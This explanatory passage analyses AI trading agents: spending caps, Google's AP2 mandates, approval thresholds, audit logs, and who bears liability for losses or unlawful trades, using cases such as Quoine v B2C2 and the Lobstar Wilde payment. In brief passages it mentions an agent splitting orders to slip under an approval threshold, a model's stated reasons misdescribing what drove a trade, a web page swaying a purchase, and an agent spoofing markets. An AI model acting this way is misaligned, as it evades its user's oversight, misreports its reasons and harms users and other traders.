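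The $2,000 purchase would fail under such a key whatever the model output. A thief who copied the key would get only the agent's restricted powers, and only until they expired. But if the user has approved an exchange and $500 trades, the account will accept a $500 purchase whether the token is good or terrible.

Other wallets put the limits in a company's systems instead of a contract. Alchemy, which sells such a wallet, reports that users of Coinbase's agentic wallets set per-session and per-transaction caps that the agent can't change. Coinbase's infrastructure holds the keys, so the agent has no access to them. The user relies on Coinbase to apply the caps correctly, as a Robinhood customer relies on Robinhood.

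### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google announced AP2, a protocol for agents that shop, in September 2025. According to a statement in Glenbrook's *Google*, the company has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away. AP2 covers payments to merchants, not orders to brokers, but its designers expect that others could adapt its method of authorising agents.

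AP2 uses "mandate" to mean a digitally signed document, which is narrower than everything the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates "closed" mandates, which approve a specific purchase, from "open" mandates, which give advance authority to buy.

| | User signs closed mandates | User signs open mandates |
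|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The finished basket and the payment | Conditions for a later purchase |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant and payment companies check | The user's signature and the purchase | The signatures, the purchase and every condition |
| Nearest equivalent in trading | Per-trade approval | A fixed rule or an open goal, depending on the conditions |

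When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. A trusted screen, which must not involve a language model, then displays the purchase. The user confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the basket, a short code that changes if anything in the basket does, so the agent can't show the user one purchase and make another.

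When the user will be away, the same screen shows a set of conditions. The signed result also includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. It should expire as soon as the task allows. Later the agent fills a basket and signs closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the conditions that concern them, and must reject it if they don't recognise one of those conditions. A merchant who is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

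In one sample open mandate, the user asks for a pair of shoes in either of two colours and a particular pair of socks, so the agent chooses only the colour of the shoes. The standard condition on items lists acceptable product codes, and a user could not express "the best opportunities" as such a list. To authorise the wallet's agent this way, the user would have to either list the permitted tokens or leave out the item condition, as the specification appears to allow, and rely on limits on the amount and the seller. The signature would then prove that the user permitted the spending, but not that the user chose the token.

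AP2's standard conditions don't match the wallet's caps perfectly either. They include a limit for each payment and a budget for repeated payments, but the budget covers the whole life of the mandate instead of resetting each day. A user who wanted a $1,000 daily cap could sign a new mandate every morning, which would also give them a daily chance to stop. The limit per payment is in cents, so $500 is entered as 50,000, but the example for the budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered 50,000 in both fields would set a $500 cap and a $50,000 budget.

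AP2's protection against using one permission for several purchases is also weaker than its other checks. It forbids the agent to do this, but payment companies only "may" reject the overlapping purchases. Relying on the agent to obey this rule is odd, since the designers treat it as a potential attacker. As a remedy, they suggest letting ordinary code, not the model, control the agent's key.

### When approval returns the decision to the user

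A user's approval can change how European regulators classify a service, but the user decides what to buy only if they would have refused something else. To make that decision, the user must see the asset, direction, amount and highest acceptable price, and know enough about the asset to judge it. Refusing should be as easy as accepting, and no trade should take place if the user doesn't respond. The platform should also build the approval screen from the order itself, as AP2's trusted screen does with the basket, because a summary written by the model could leave out important details.

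| Form of approval | What the user decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full confirmation | Every trade, if the user reads the proposals | The user's attention runs out as trades multiply |
| Approval above a threshold | Large trades only | The agent can split a large trade into small ones |
| Batch approval | Each trade the batch names | Prices and news can change before the orders go out |
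| Notice after the event | Whether to keep the asset or sell it | The money is already at risk |

Suppose the user must approve any trade of $500 or more, and the daily cap is still $1,000. The agent can place two $499 orders a day and invest $9,980 in ten days without approval. It could do this without intending to avoid the approval rule, since an agent whose $600 order is held up may try a smaller one. A better threshold would apply to the total of all purchases since the user's last approval.

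A batch that names five shares and an amount for each is five orders, and a user who has read it has decided on all five. A batch described as "up to five technology shares" only sets a limit, and the agent still picks the shares. Telling the user after a purchase is too late for them to decide on it, but it can reduce the damage. The user who woke to find that the $2,000 token had halved could still sell it for $1,000 before it fell further.

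Full confirmation works only as well as the user's checking, and experiments on automated aids give reason to doubt that users will check carefully. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who used it missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than people without it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the same researchers, reported that people made fewer of these errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

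Those experiments are old and had nothing to do with investing. Users have their own money at stake, which may make them more careful, much as accountability did for the participants. But the participants could have caught the computer's mistakes by checking their instruments, and no instrument shows whether a token is a good buy. The CFA Institute's blog post on AI trading warns that professionals may also come to presume a system's outputs are correct, though this is an opinion rather than a measured result.

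The user's time is the other constraint. A user who spends ten minutes a day on approvals can give five minutes to each of two proposals, 30 seconds to each of 20, or about 1.5 seconds to each of 390, the number an agent would make by proposing a trade every minute of a 6.5-hour trading day.

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum published on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action. The published text applies this to shopping agents as well as trading agents and doesn't give speed as the reason. Adoni reports that Breeden made a narrower point in the question session, that human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading.

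Breeden suggested exploring safeguards similar to circuit breakers and kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. These would protect the financial system, but one customer's $2,000 purchase would never trigger them. Breeden's doubts are convincing for a firm whose agents trade all day, but less so for the wallet, whose owner can choose how fast the agent trades. An agent limited to two orders a day leaves the owner plenty of time to approve each one. Waiting until breakfast would usually cost the owner little money, since in the example of eight tokens the choice of hour mattered far less than the choice of token.

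Users may still tire of approval requests and raise the threshold. CFA Institute describes this pattern in investment firms, which widen a system's limits to reduce interruptions and never tighten them again. One defence is to delay any loosening of a limit but apply any tightening immediately. Starknet Agentic's wallet already delays changes to its underlying contract, and a wallet could also delay increases to a user's cap. CFA Institute also advises firms to monitor how often a system operates close to its limits. If 18 of an agent's 20 orders are for exactly $500, the cap is determining the size of its trades, and raising it would probably make them all larger.

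### Records to keep

If a trade leads to litigation, the first difficulty may be establishing what happened. Aristidou, the lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects that the decisive question may initially be whether anyone can reconstruct the events, and only later who is liable. For the 3 a.m. purchase, a full record would contain the following:

| Record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Mandate | The eight words, the account settings and every later change, with times |
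| Limits | The caps, the permitted assets and the assets the platform offered that night |
| Agent | The exact model version, its settings, the developer's standing instructions and the available tools |
| Data seen | The prices, web pages, account details and stored memories that reached the model, with times |
| Alternatives and reasons | Other tokens mentioned in the model's output, and the reasons it gave |
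| Checks | Each limit tested, the result, and any warning, refusal or override |
| Approvals | What the screen displayed, who responded, how and when |
| Orders | Every order sent, changed or cancelled, with the price, time and fees of each completed trade |

Developers change the model behind a brand name such as "ChatGPT", so the name alone isn't enough to identify the model. Web pages also change, so the agent's software should save the text it retrieved, not just the address.

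No single company is likely to hold all of this. The platform has the orders and the tool requests that reached it, the developer may have the prompts and the model's output, and the user may have little more than a push notification. The records are much easier to join if they share a reference number. In AP2, both mandates contain a hash of the same basket, and the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which the agent can't forge. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how a user would obtain them. Gong proposes that firms put the mandate, the version of the policy in force, the quote, the payment and any referral to a person into one "evidence envelope", and notes that no common standard for this has emerged.

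The keeper of a log can also make later tampering visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. Anyone who changes an old entry then breaks the chain unless they recalculate every later hash, so an outsider, such as the user or an auditor, should hold a copy of the latest hash. The chain can then show that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider received that copy, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them.

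### Why a model's stated reasons are weaker evidence

An investigator can check a log of inputs and actions against the exchange's record of the price and the broker's record of the order. The model's stated reasons are just more of its output, and they can sound sensible without describing what led to the trade, as in the insider-trading simulation.

Suppose the agent says it bought the token because of "rising trading volume". The log shows that it never requested volume figures and that it opened a web page promoting the token 40 seconds before placing the order. Unless the page or some other input mentioned volume, the explanation can't be right as it stands. Because the log identifies the page, the investigator can also replay the night with and without it. If the agent buys the token in 18 of 20 replays with the page and in 2 of 20 without it, the page probably influenced the purchase.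 The log alone could not have shown this, since it records only that the agent opened the page before placing the order.

The model's stated reasons are still worth keeping, especially those it produced before the order. If its output included a warning that the user might need the money for rent and the agent bought the token anyway, the warning was available in time to stop the trade. An explanation the user requests the next morning is less useful, because the model may be inferring its reasons from the record of the purchase.

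Gong points out that an agent can be explainable but unauthorised, or authorised but manipulated. Even if the agent accurately explains an excellent reason for buying the token, only the mandate and the record of changes to it can show that the user permitted the purchase.

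## Working out who answers for a loss or an unlawful trade

A user who loses money on an agent's trade has to establish what went wrong before deciding whom to claim against. The agent may have chosen badly among the trades the mandate allowed, misread the instruction, or traded outside the mandate. Or part of the software may have failed.

### Sorting the failure

| Failure | Example | Natural defendant | What often defeats the claim |
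|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choice within the mandate | The agent buys a volatile token under an open goal | A firm that undertook to choose investments for the user | No firm undertook to choose |
| Misreading | The user asks for Ford and the agent buys General Motors | The developer | The instruction had two sensible meanings |
| Trade outside the mandate | The agent puts 35% of the wallet into one token despite a 20% cap | Whoever undertook to enforce the cap | The cap was only in the prompt |
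| Malfunction | The software sends one $500 order ten times | Whoever ran the part that failed | The terms of service, or an update the user ignored |

With good records, a reviewer can usually identify the failure in four checks:

1. Compare the order in the model's output with the order that reached the market. If they differ, or if the software repeated an order or lost data it needed, there was a malfunction.
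2. Compare the order with every limit that applied at the time. If it broke one, the trade was outside the mandate.
3. Compare the order with the words of the instruction. If no sensible reader would have understood them that way, the agent misread them.
4. If the order passes all these checks, the agent made a choice that the mandate allowed. Ask whether the choice was careless, given the information available to the agent.

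One trade can fail several checks. An agent that loses its record of a purchase may buy the same token again and exceed a cap. The user can then claim against the company whose software lost the record and against the one that should have enforced the cap.

The 3 a.m. purchase passes the first three checks, because almost no purchase could contradict "seize the best opportunities". The user can therefore complain only that the choice was bad. The $1,000 loss doesn't prove carelessness, since careful managers lose money too. The user would need to identify a firm that had undertaken to choose investments with care, and then show that it failed to do so, for example because a competent manager would have asked about next month's rent. If there is no such firm, the user bears the loss.

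The complaint is stronger if the agent's supplier gained from the choice. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told Adoni that brokers' controls will matter most when an agent favours products that earn the platform higher commissions or other benefits. A firm that owes its client loyalty would find such a pattern hard to defend, even if each purchase looked reasonable.

When an agent trades outside its mandate, whom the user can claim against depends on where the user set the limit. If the user entered the 20% cap in the platform's settings and the platform let a larger order through, the claim is against the platform for failing to apply a limit it offered to apply. If the user only typed the cap into the prompt, the platform may never have known about it. The claim is then against the developer, whose terms probably warn that the model makes mistakes.

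### Is the loss $900 or $2,100?

Suppose the mandate caps any position at 20% of the $10,000 wallet. The agent buys $3,500 of a token in a single order, which is 35% of the wallet, and the token falls 60%.

| Part of the purchase | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Within the cap | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Above the cap | $1,500 | $900 |
| Total | $3,500 | $2,100 |

The reviewer should first confirm that the agent bought too much, because a price rise alone can also take a position to 35%. If the agent had bought $2,000 of the token and the holding had then risen to about $4,308 in a wallet of $12,308, it would make up 35% of the wallet even though the purchase was within the cap. The mandate should specify whether the cap applies only to purchases or to holdings at all times, because that determines whether the agent then had to sell.

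The argument for awarding $900 compares the user's position with what it would have been if the agent had obeyed the cap:

1. Compensation should put the user where they would have been without the breach.
2. Without the breach, the agent would have bought $2,000 of the token.
3. That holding would have lost $1,200 anyway.

So the breach cost the user $900. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in AIB Group v Mark Redler (2014). A bank lent £3.3 million on the understanding that its solicitors would clear an earlier mortgage on the borrowers' house. The solicitors left about £309,000 of that mortgage unpaid. The borrowers defaulted, and the bank claimed its whole loss of about £2.5 million. The court awarded about £274,000, because the bank would have lost the rest even if the solicitors had followed their instructions.

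The argument for $2,100 is that the agent placed a single order for $3,500, which the mandate did not allow. Under agency law, a client who adopts an unauthorised transaction afterwards must adopt all of it or none, so it seems odd to let the defendant split one order into a permitted part and a forbidden part. The argument is weaker if the agent bought $2,000 in one order and then $1,500 in a second, because only the second order broke the cap.

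Supporters of the larger award can also attack premise 2. Nobody knows whether the agent would have bought $2,000 of the token under the cap, and the party that caused the breach also caused that uncertainty. Replaying the night could help estimate what the agent would have done. Suppose an investigator replays it 20 times with the cap enforced, and the agent buys $2,000 of the token in 16 replays and holds cash in the other four. The average loss under the cap is then 0.8 × $1,200 = $960, and the average cost of the breach is $2,100 − $960 = $1,140. A court that treats whatever is more likely than not as certain would still award $2,100 − $1,200 = $900.

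The $900 figure is also correct only if the other $1,500 would have stayed in cash. If the agent would have put it into an asset that rose 10%, the user has lost another $150, for a total of $1,050. If it would have bought a different token that also fell 60%, the breach caused no loss.

The $900 award is the better starting point when the user was willing to hold the token and objects only to how much the agent bought. The user then bears the loss from the risk they accepted, and the defendant bears the rest. The case for $2,100 is much stronger if the user can show that a properly working agent would not have bought the token at all, for instance because the mandate also excluded tokens less than a year old.

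What the user did after learning of the trade can reduce either figure. Suppose the user saw the notification after the token had fallen 20%, when the $1,500 above the cap had lost $300. If the user kept the whole holding in the hope of a recovery, the defendant can argue that the next $600 of loss resulted from the user's own decision. If that argument were unavailable, the user could wait, keep any profit and claim compensation for any loss.

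### Whether the trade binds the user

Whichever figure is right, the user usually can't recover that amount from the token's seller. The reason lies in American agency law, though the law applies in an unexpected way when software places the order.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises American common law. It was produced by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship exists when one person, the client, and another person, the legal agent, agree that the agent will act on the client's behalf and under the client's control. The legal agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the client has said or done, that the client wants the act. They have apparent authority if the client's own words or conduct lead an outsider to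 reasonably believe that they are authorised.

A human manager who put 35% of a client's money into a token despite a 20% cap would lack actual authority for the order. The purchase could still bind the client through apparent authority if the client had presented the manager to the seller as someone entitled to trade. The client could then recover from the manager, who had a duty to stay within the cap.

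An AI agent doesn't fit this scheme, because only a person, a company or another body that can hold rights and obligations can be a legal agent. The Restatement's commentary on this definition expressly excludes computer programs. It treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and an unforeseen malfunction like the failure of any other tool. On that view, the $3,500 order is the user's own order, placed with a faulty tool, so the seller doesn't need to rely on apparent authority.

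This is harsh on the user, who can't get compensation from the software and has to find a person or company that promised to keep to the cap or to take care. The commentary predates software that can choose a token by itself, so a court might apply the rules on authority by analogy. On an anonymous exchange the result would usually be the same, because the seller doesn't know about the cap. It could differ if the seller had received a signed mandate containing the limit, as merchants do under Google's payment protocol, and had still sold more than the limit allowed, because a seller who has seen the cap can't reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it.

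A company that supplies software can sometimes be a legal agent, even though the software can't. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Mobley v Workday, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that the supplier of an AI system for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's legal agent. It also cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Neither case concerned investments, but a user could try to argue that a developer that accepted a mandate to trade was acting as the user's legal agent.

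Statutes on automated contracts also favour the seller. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows two parties' programs to form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a party from escaping a contract solely because a program helped make it, if the program's action is legally attributable to that party. Both statutes exclude some transactions that other commercial law governs, including some in securities.

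Courts elsewhere reach similar results without such statutes. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on an English case about software that issued insurance policies. The insurers had supplied the criteria in advance, and the policies bound them even though they didn't know about each one when the software issued it. A user who gives an agent an open goal supplies far fewer criteria than those insurers did, but the other party to the trade can't see that. Sophie Gerber, of the reporting company TRAction, told Adoni that even under current terms and conditions, a court is "very unlikely" to treat an agent's trades as invalid.

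### Terms that put the risk on the user

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Webull holds customers solely responsible for verifying order details. SoFi's Composer makes clients bear the risk of any departure from the AI-generated strategy's logic. Even Coinbase Advisor, which accepts a fiduciary duty, tells customers that they take full responsibility for their trading.

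According to Finder, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects American brokerage accounts, also doesn't cover losses from falling prices or unsuitable advice. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails and assets are missing.

Besides the ban on waivers in American securities statutes, other laws limit what such terms can achieve. Many American states refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and California also bars terms that excuse a party's own fraud or violation of the law. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding its liability to a consumer for failing to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. British financial rules also stop a firm from excluding duties it owes clients under those rules. EU law makes unfair terms in consumer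 contracts non-binding.

These limits help the user only if the platform has failed in some duty. A broker that received the 3 a.m. order and carried it out correctly can argue that it did its job, whether or not its terms include a clause about risk. If the broker's software sent the order ten times, the broker would need to rely on the clause, and a court would have more reason to examine it.

Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, read Robinhood's wording as suggesting that users are responsible even for civil, regulatory or criminal violations by the agent. But prosecutors and regulators are not parties to the contract between the broker and its customer, so they can still pursue the broker or the developer. At most, the clause might help Robinhood recover some of its own losses from the customer.

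Quoine, the Singapore exchange, also had protective terms on its website, which disclaimed responsibility for users' losses and reserved the right to change the terms without notice. In March 2017, it posted a risk statement there saying it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". A month later, it used this power to cancel trades with the trading firm B2C2. The trial judge held that the statement had never become part of Quoine's contract with B2C2, which described a filled order as irreversible. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that nothing in the contract allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, so Quoine had breached the contract.

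### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

The fault began on 13 April 2017, when Quoine updated the passwords for several systems but forgot to make the necessary changes to its own trading program, which accounted for about 98% of the platform's market-making trades. The program stopped placing new orders in the ether–bitcoin market, and its existing orders ran out over six days. When Quoine's software then bought ether for two customers, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at market rates.

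The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's defence of mistake partly because of Mr Boonen's state of mind, which it treated as B2C2's knowledge because the programs were deterministic. He had first set a very high emergency price for ether, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. His main aims were to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The court also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, which was not a mistake about the terms of the trades, as the defence required.

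Quoine lost on breach of contract but overturned a finding that it had held B2C2's bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The judge had left the amount of compensation for a later hearing.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. B2C2's own reaction suggested that such a trader would have thought something had gone wrong, because Mr Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the law should allow a court to undo such trades when everyone could see the error at once and no outsider had relied on them.

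### Does that reasoning fit a language model?

The majority could examine the programmer's reasons because the programmer, Mr Boonen, had chosen the price himself. A legal article on the case, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, asks whose state of mind matters when a non-deterministic AI makes the contract with no human involved at the time.

Suppose a seller mistakenly offers a token worth $100 for $1, and the wallet's agent buys 2,000 of them at 3 a.m. Before the order, the model's output includes a remark that the price is almost certainly an error. The developer has never heard of the token, and the user is asleep. If only the developer's and user's knowledge counts, the seller may have no remedy, even though the log contains a description of the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted two commentators who warned, about trading algorithms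 in general, that if a party had to know of the mistake at the moment of contracting, anyone could avoid the law of mistake by leaving the trade to a program.

The majority's method should apply when a particular person settled the term in dispute, whether or not the software is deterministic. A language model can repeat itself almost exactly without anyone having chosen its replies. But if the user tells the agent to offer ether at 10 bitcoin whenever there are no other offers, the user is in Mr Boonen's position, even if a language model places the order.

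The majority's reasoning could extend to some cases where the user gave the agent an open goal. The judges were willing to consider what the programmer and the person running the algorithm knew, up to the time of the contract. That would cover a user who told the agent to look for sellers' typing errors, or who noticed such purchases and let them continue. It could also cover a developer whose tests had shown that the agent exploited obvious errors. It would not cover a user who typed an eight-word instruction and went to bed before the agent traded.

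Mance's test would deal with that case better, because it depends on what the circumstances would have revealed to a reasonable person, however the software produced the order. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation, similarly prevents a party from relying on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the party knew or should have known this. The disadvantage is that traders could not be sure an unusually good price would stand. Courts could limit this uncertainty by reserving the rule for prices as extreme as those in the Quoine case.

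### Tyndaris and the AI-run account

Tyndaris v VWM, a dispute in the English High Court, concerned a manager that had promised to choose investments for a client, which no firm had done in the Quoine case. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) describes each side's written case.

In 2017, Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to use an AI system called K1 to run an account for VWM. VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. K1 was supposed to predict market sentiment from news, social media and other data, and to set its own limits on losses. Live trading began in December 2017, and the notional amount invested reached $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and VWM demanded that trading stop.

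Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The issues included how Tyndaris had tested the system, whether it had the expertise to run it, whether it had acted as a prudent manager, and how much human intervention was appropriate. VWM had originally wanted a fund without human intervention, which would have made it harder for VWM to complain that no one had intervened.

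The trial was due in mid-2020, but no judgment on these issues seems to have followed, most likely because the parties settled. So the case didn't establish who answers for an AI system's investment decisions. It does show why it helps to have an identifiable manager. VWM could rely on what Tyndaris had promised about the system, so it didn't have to prove that any trade was outside the mandate. A user who bought a trading agent because of claims about its testing or past returns might have a similar case against the developer, but the owner of the wallet, who connected a general-purpose model to a broker, may have received no such promises.

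Simmons & Simmons also predicted that defendants would try to blame the AI's independent decisions for the loss, but doubted that this would persuade a court. A manager that buys or licenses its system can still be responsible to its customers for the results.

### A small tip that emptied a wallet

A mistaken payment in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify a defendant when the agent's owner also set it up. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, ran on the OpenClaw framework and had a crypto wallet that started with $50,000. Strangers had created a token in its name and sent it 5% of the supply. On 22 February, a man on X asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its own token for him and then sent him all the tokens it held, about 52 million.

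The agent's owner, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash, gives the best account of the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. That morning, the agent's session had stopped working because the name of a tool request exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, which erased the agent's working record of the conversation. The agent read its old messages and resumed its habit of tipping strangers, but it no longer had a record of the tokens it already owned. It checked its balance only after buying the $300 of tokens, and took all 52 million tokens there to be the ones it had just bought.

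Finder presents the incident as an example of a system misreading a plain-language instruction. Pash's account points instead to a malfunction, in which the agent was trying to send a small tip but had the wrong figure for its purchase. Pash has an interest in the story because the publicity raised the token's price and the wallet's fee income. Some traders wondered whether it was a stunt. His technical explanation is detailed and plausible, but the blockchain record can confirm only the transfer, not its cause.

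The size of the loss is also disputed. The agent's own post and ForkLog put it at about $250,000, Pash at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000. But the recipient reportedly received only about $40,000 when he sold the tokens within about 15 minutes, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large holding. A claim for $441,000 would therefore assume a price the owner might not have been able to get either. The same tokens were later worth almost $550,000 on paper, so the size of the loss also depends on the date of valuation.

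The owner could sue the recipient, since many legal systems require a person who receives money by mistake to return it, and someone who asks for 4 SOL and receives 5% of a token's supply has good reason to suspect an error. But the owner would first have to identify the recipient, who might already have spent the money. A claim against OpenClaw's developers would be harder, because Pash was running an older version and believed a later one had fixed the fault. Pash had built the agent, given it the wallet and let it make payments on its own, so he seems to bear most of the responsibility. A cap of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the payment whatever the agent's records showed.

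### When the trade breaks the law

Compensation rules decide which private party bears a loss. Market-abuse laws protect other traders, so an agent can break them even while making money for its user. Suppose the wallet's agent places large orders to sell a thinly traded asset, buys at the lower price that results, and then cancels the sell orders. This resembles spoofing, which American commodities law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

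The user intended only to make money, and software has no intent that American law recognises. Lawyers on LexBlog explain that the spoofing rule requires intent, and one of the CFTC's main anti-fraud rules requires intentional or reckless conduct. They consider it unclear who, if anyone, has the required state of mind when an autonomous agent trades. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules cover their use of AI, but didn't address this problem.

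Still, there are several ways in which a person could have the required state of mind:

| Person | Evidence that could show intent or recklessness |
|---|---|
| User | Asked for the tactic, or saw the cancelled orders in the log and left the agent running |
| Developer | Designed the agent to use the tactic, or saw it in tests and released the agent anyway |
| Platform | Knew that an account was manipulating prices and helped it to continue |

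Recklessness usually means disregarding a danger that the person knew about or that was too obvious to miss, which is more than carelessness. A user who has never heard of spoofing and sees only a rising balance is probably not reckless on the first night. If the platform sends a warning about the cancelled orders and the user restarts the agent with the same instruction, a regulator has a much better case.

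Blycha and colleagues argue that published reports of agents exceeding their instructions make harm of that kind foreseeable, even if nobody predicted the exact trade. Foreseeability helps to prove negligence, but it isn't enough for an offence that requires intent. A user can know that agents sometimes misbehave without intending this agent to spoof. If neither the user, the developer nor the platform had the required state of mind, an agent could manipulate a price without anyone having committed spoofing. The user may still lose the profit, because in American civil cases a court can order someone who is not accused of wrongdoing to give up illegal gains that they have no legitimate claim to.

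Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation and its British version, regulators can penalise orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price without having to prove intent, although criminal prosecution generally requires proof of intent. MiCA has similar rules for crypto-assets. A user in Lyon whose agent placed the cancelled sell orders could therefore face a penalty that a user in Los Angeles might avoid.

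A platform may also have to answer for failing to notice suspicious orders, even if it did not intend to manipulate the market. European rules require firms that professionally arrange trades to detect and report such orders. Aristidou told Adoni that "the AI did it" is "not a defence to inadequate surveillance".

### California's law on AI defences

California bars a similar excuse in civil claims. Assembly Bill 316, which the state passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

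In the wallet example, the law would stop the developer from arguing that it isn't liable because the model picked the token by itself. The law would still let the developer argue that the user's vague instruction caused the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also applies to people who use AI, so a user whose agent harmed other traders could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence either.

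The law only removes a defence, so the wallet's owner would still have to show that the developer broke a contract, made a false statement or breached a duty of care. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially when a contract between the parties covers the matter. A manipulation claim may still require proof of intent.

California filed a case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 that may help show what care developers owe. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case follows alleged cyberattacks, so a ruling might not apply to a user's trading losses.

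Blycha and colleagues also describe strict liability as an unsettled question. It would make whoever deploys an agent pay for harm without proof of fault. They propose a registry linking each agent to a responsible person, so they have an interest in emphasising the gaps in current law. Strict liability could protect outsiders, but it might not help the wallet's owner, who arguably deployed the agent.

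### European product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. The user in Lyon might therefore try to recover the $1,000 by showing that the agent was defective.

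That claim would fail because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. Under its preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability on its own. A token that halves in price has not been destroyed or corrupted, so the user's loss is purely economic.

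The result might be different if the agent's software malfunctioned and deleted the only copy of the wallet's signing key. The key is data, and without it the user could not move the tokens. The directive covers material losses that result from destroyed data, so the user could argue that the developer owes the value of the whole wallet. For a bad trade, the user would have to rely on contract, financial regulation or national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.
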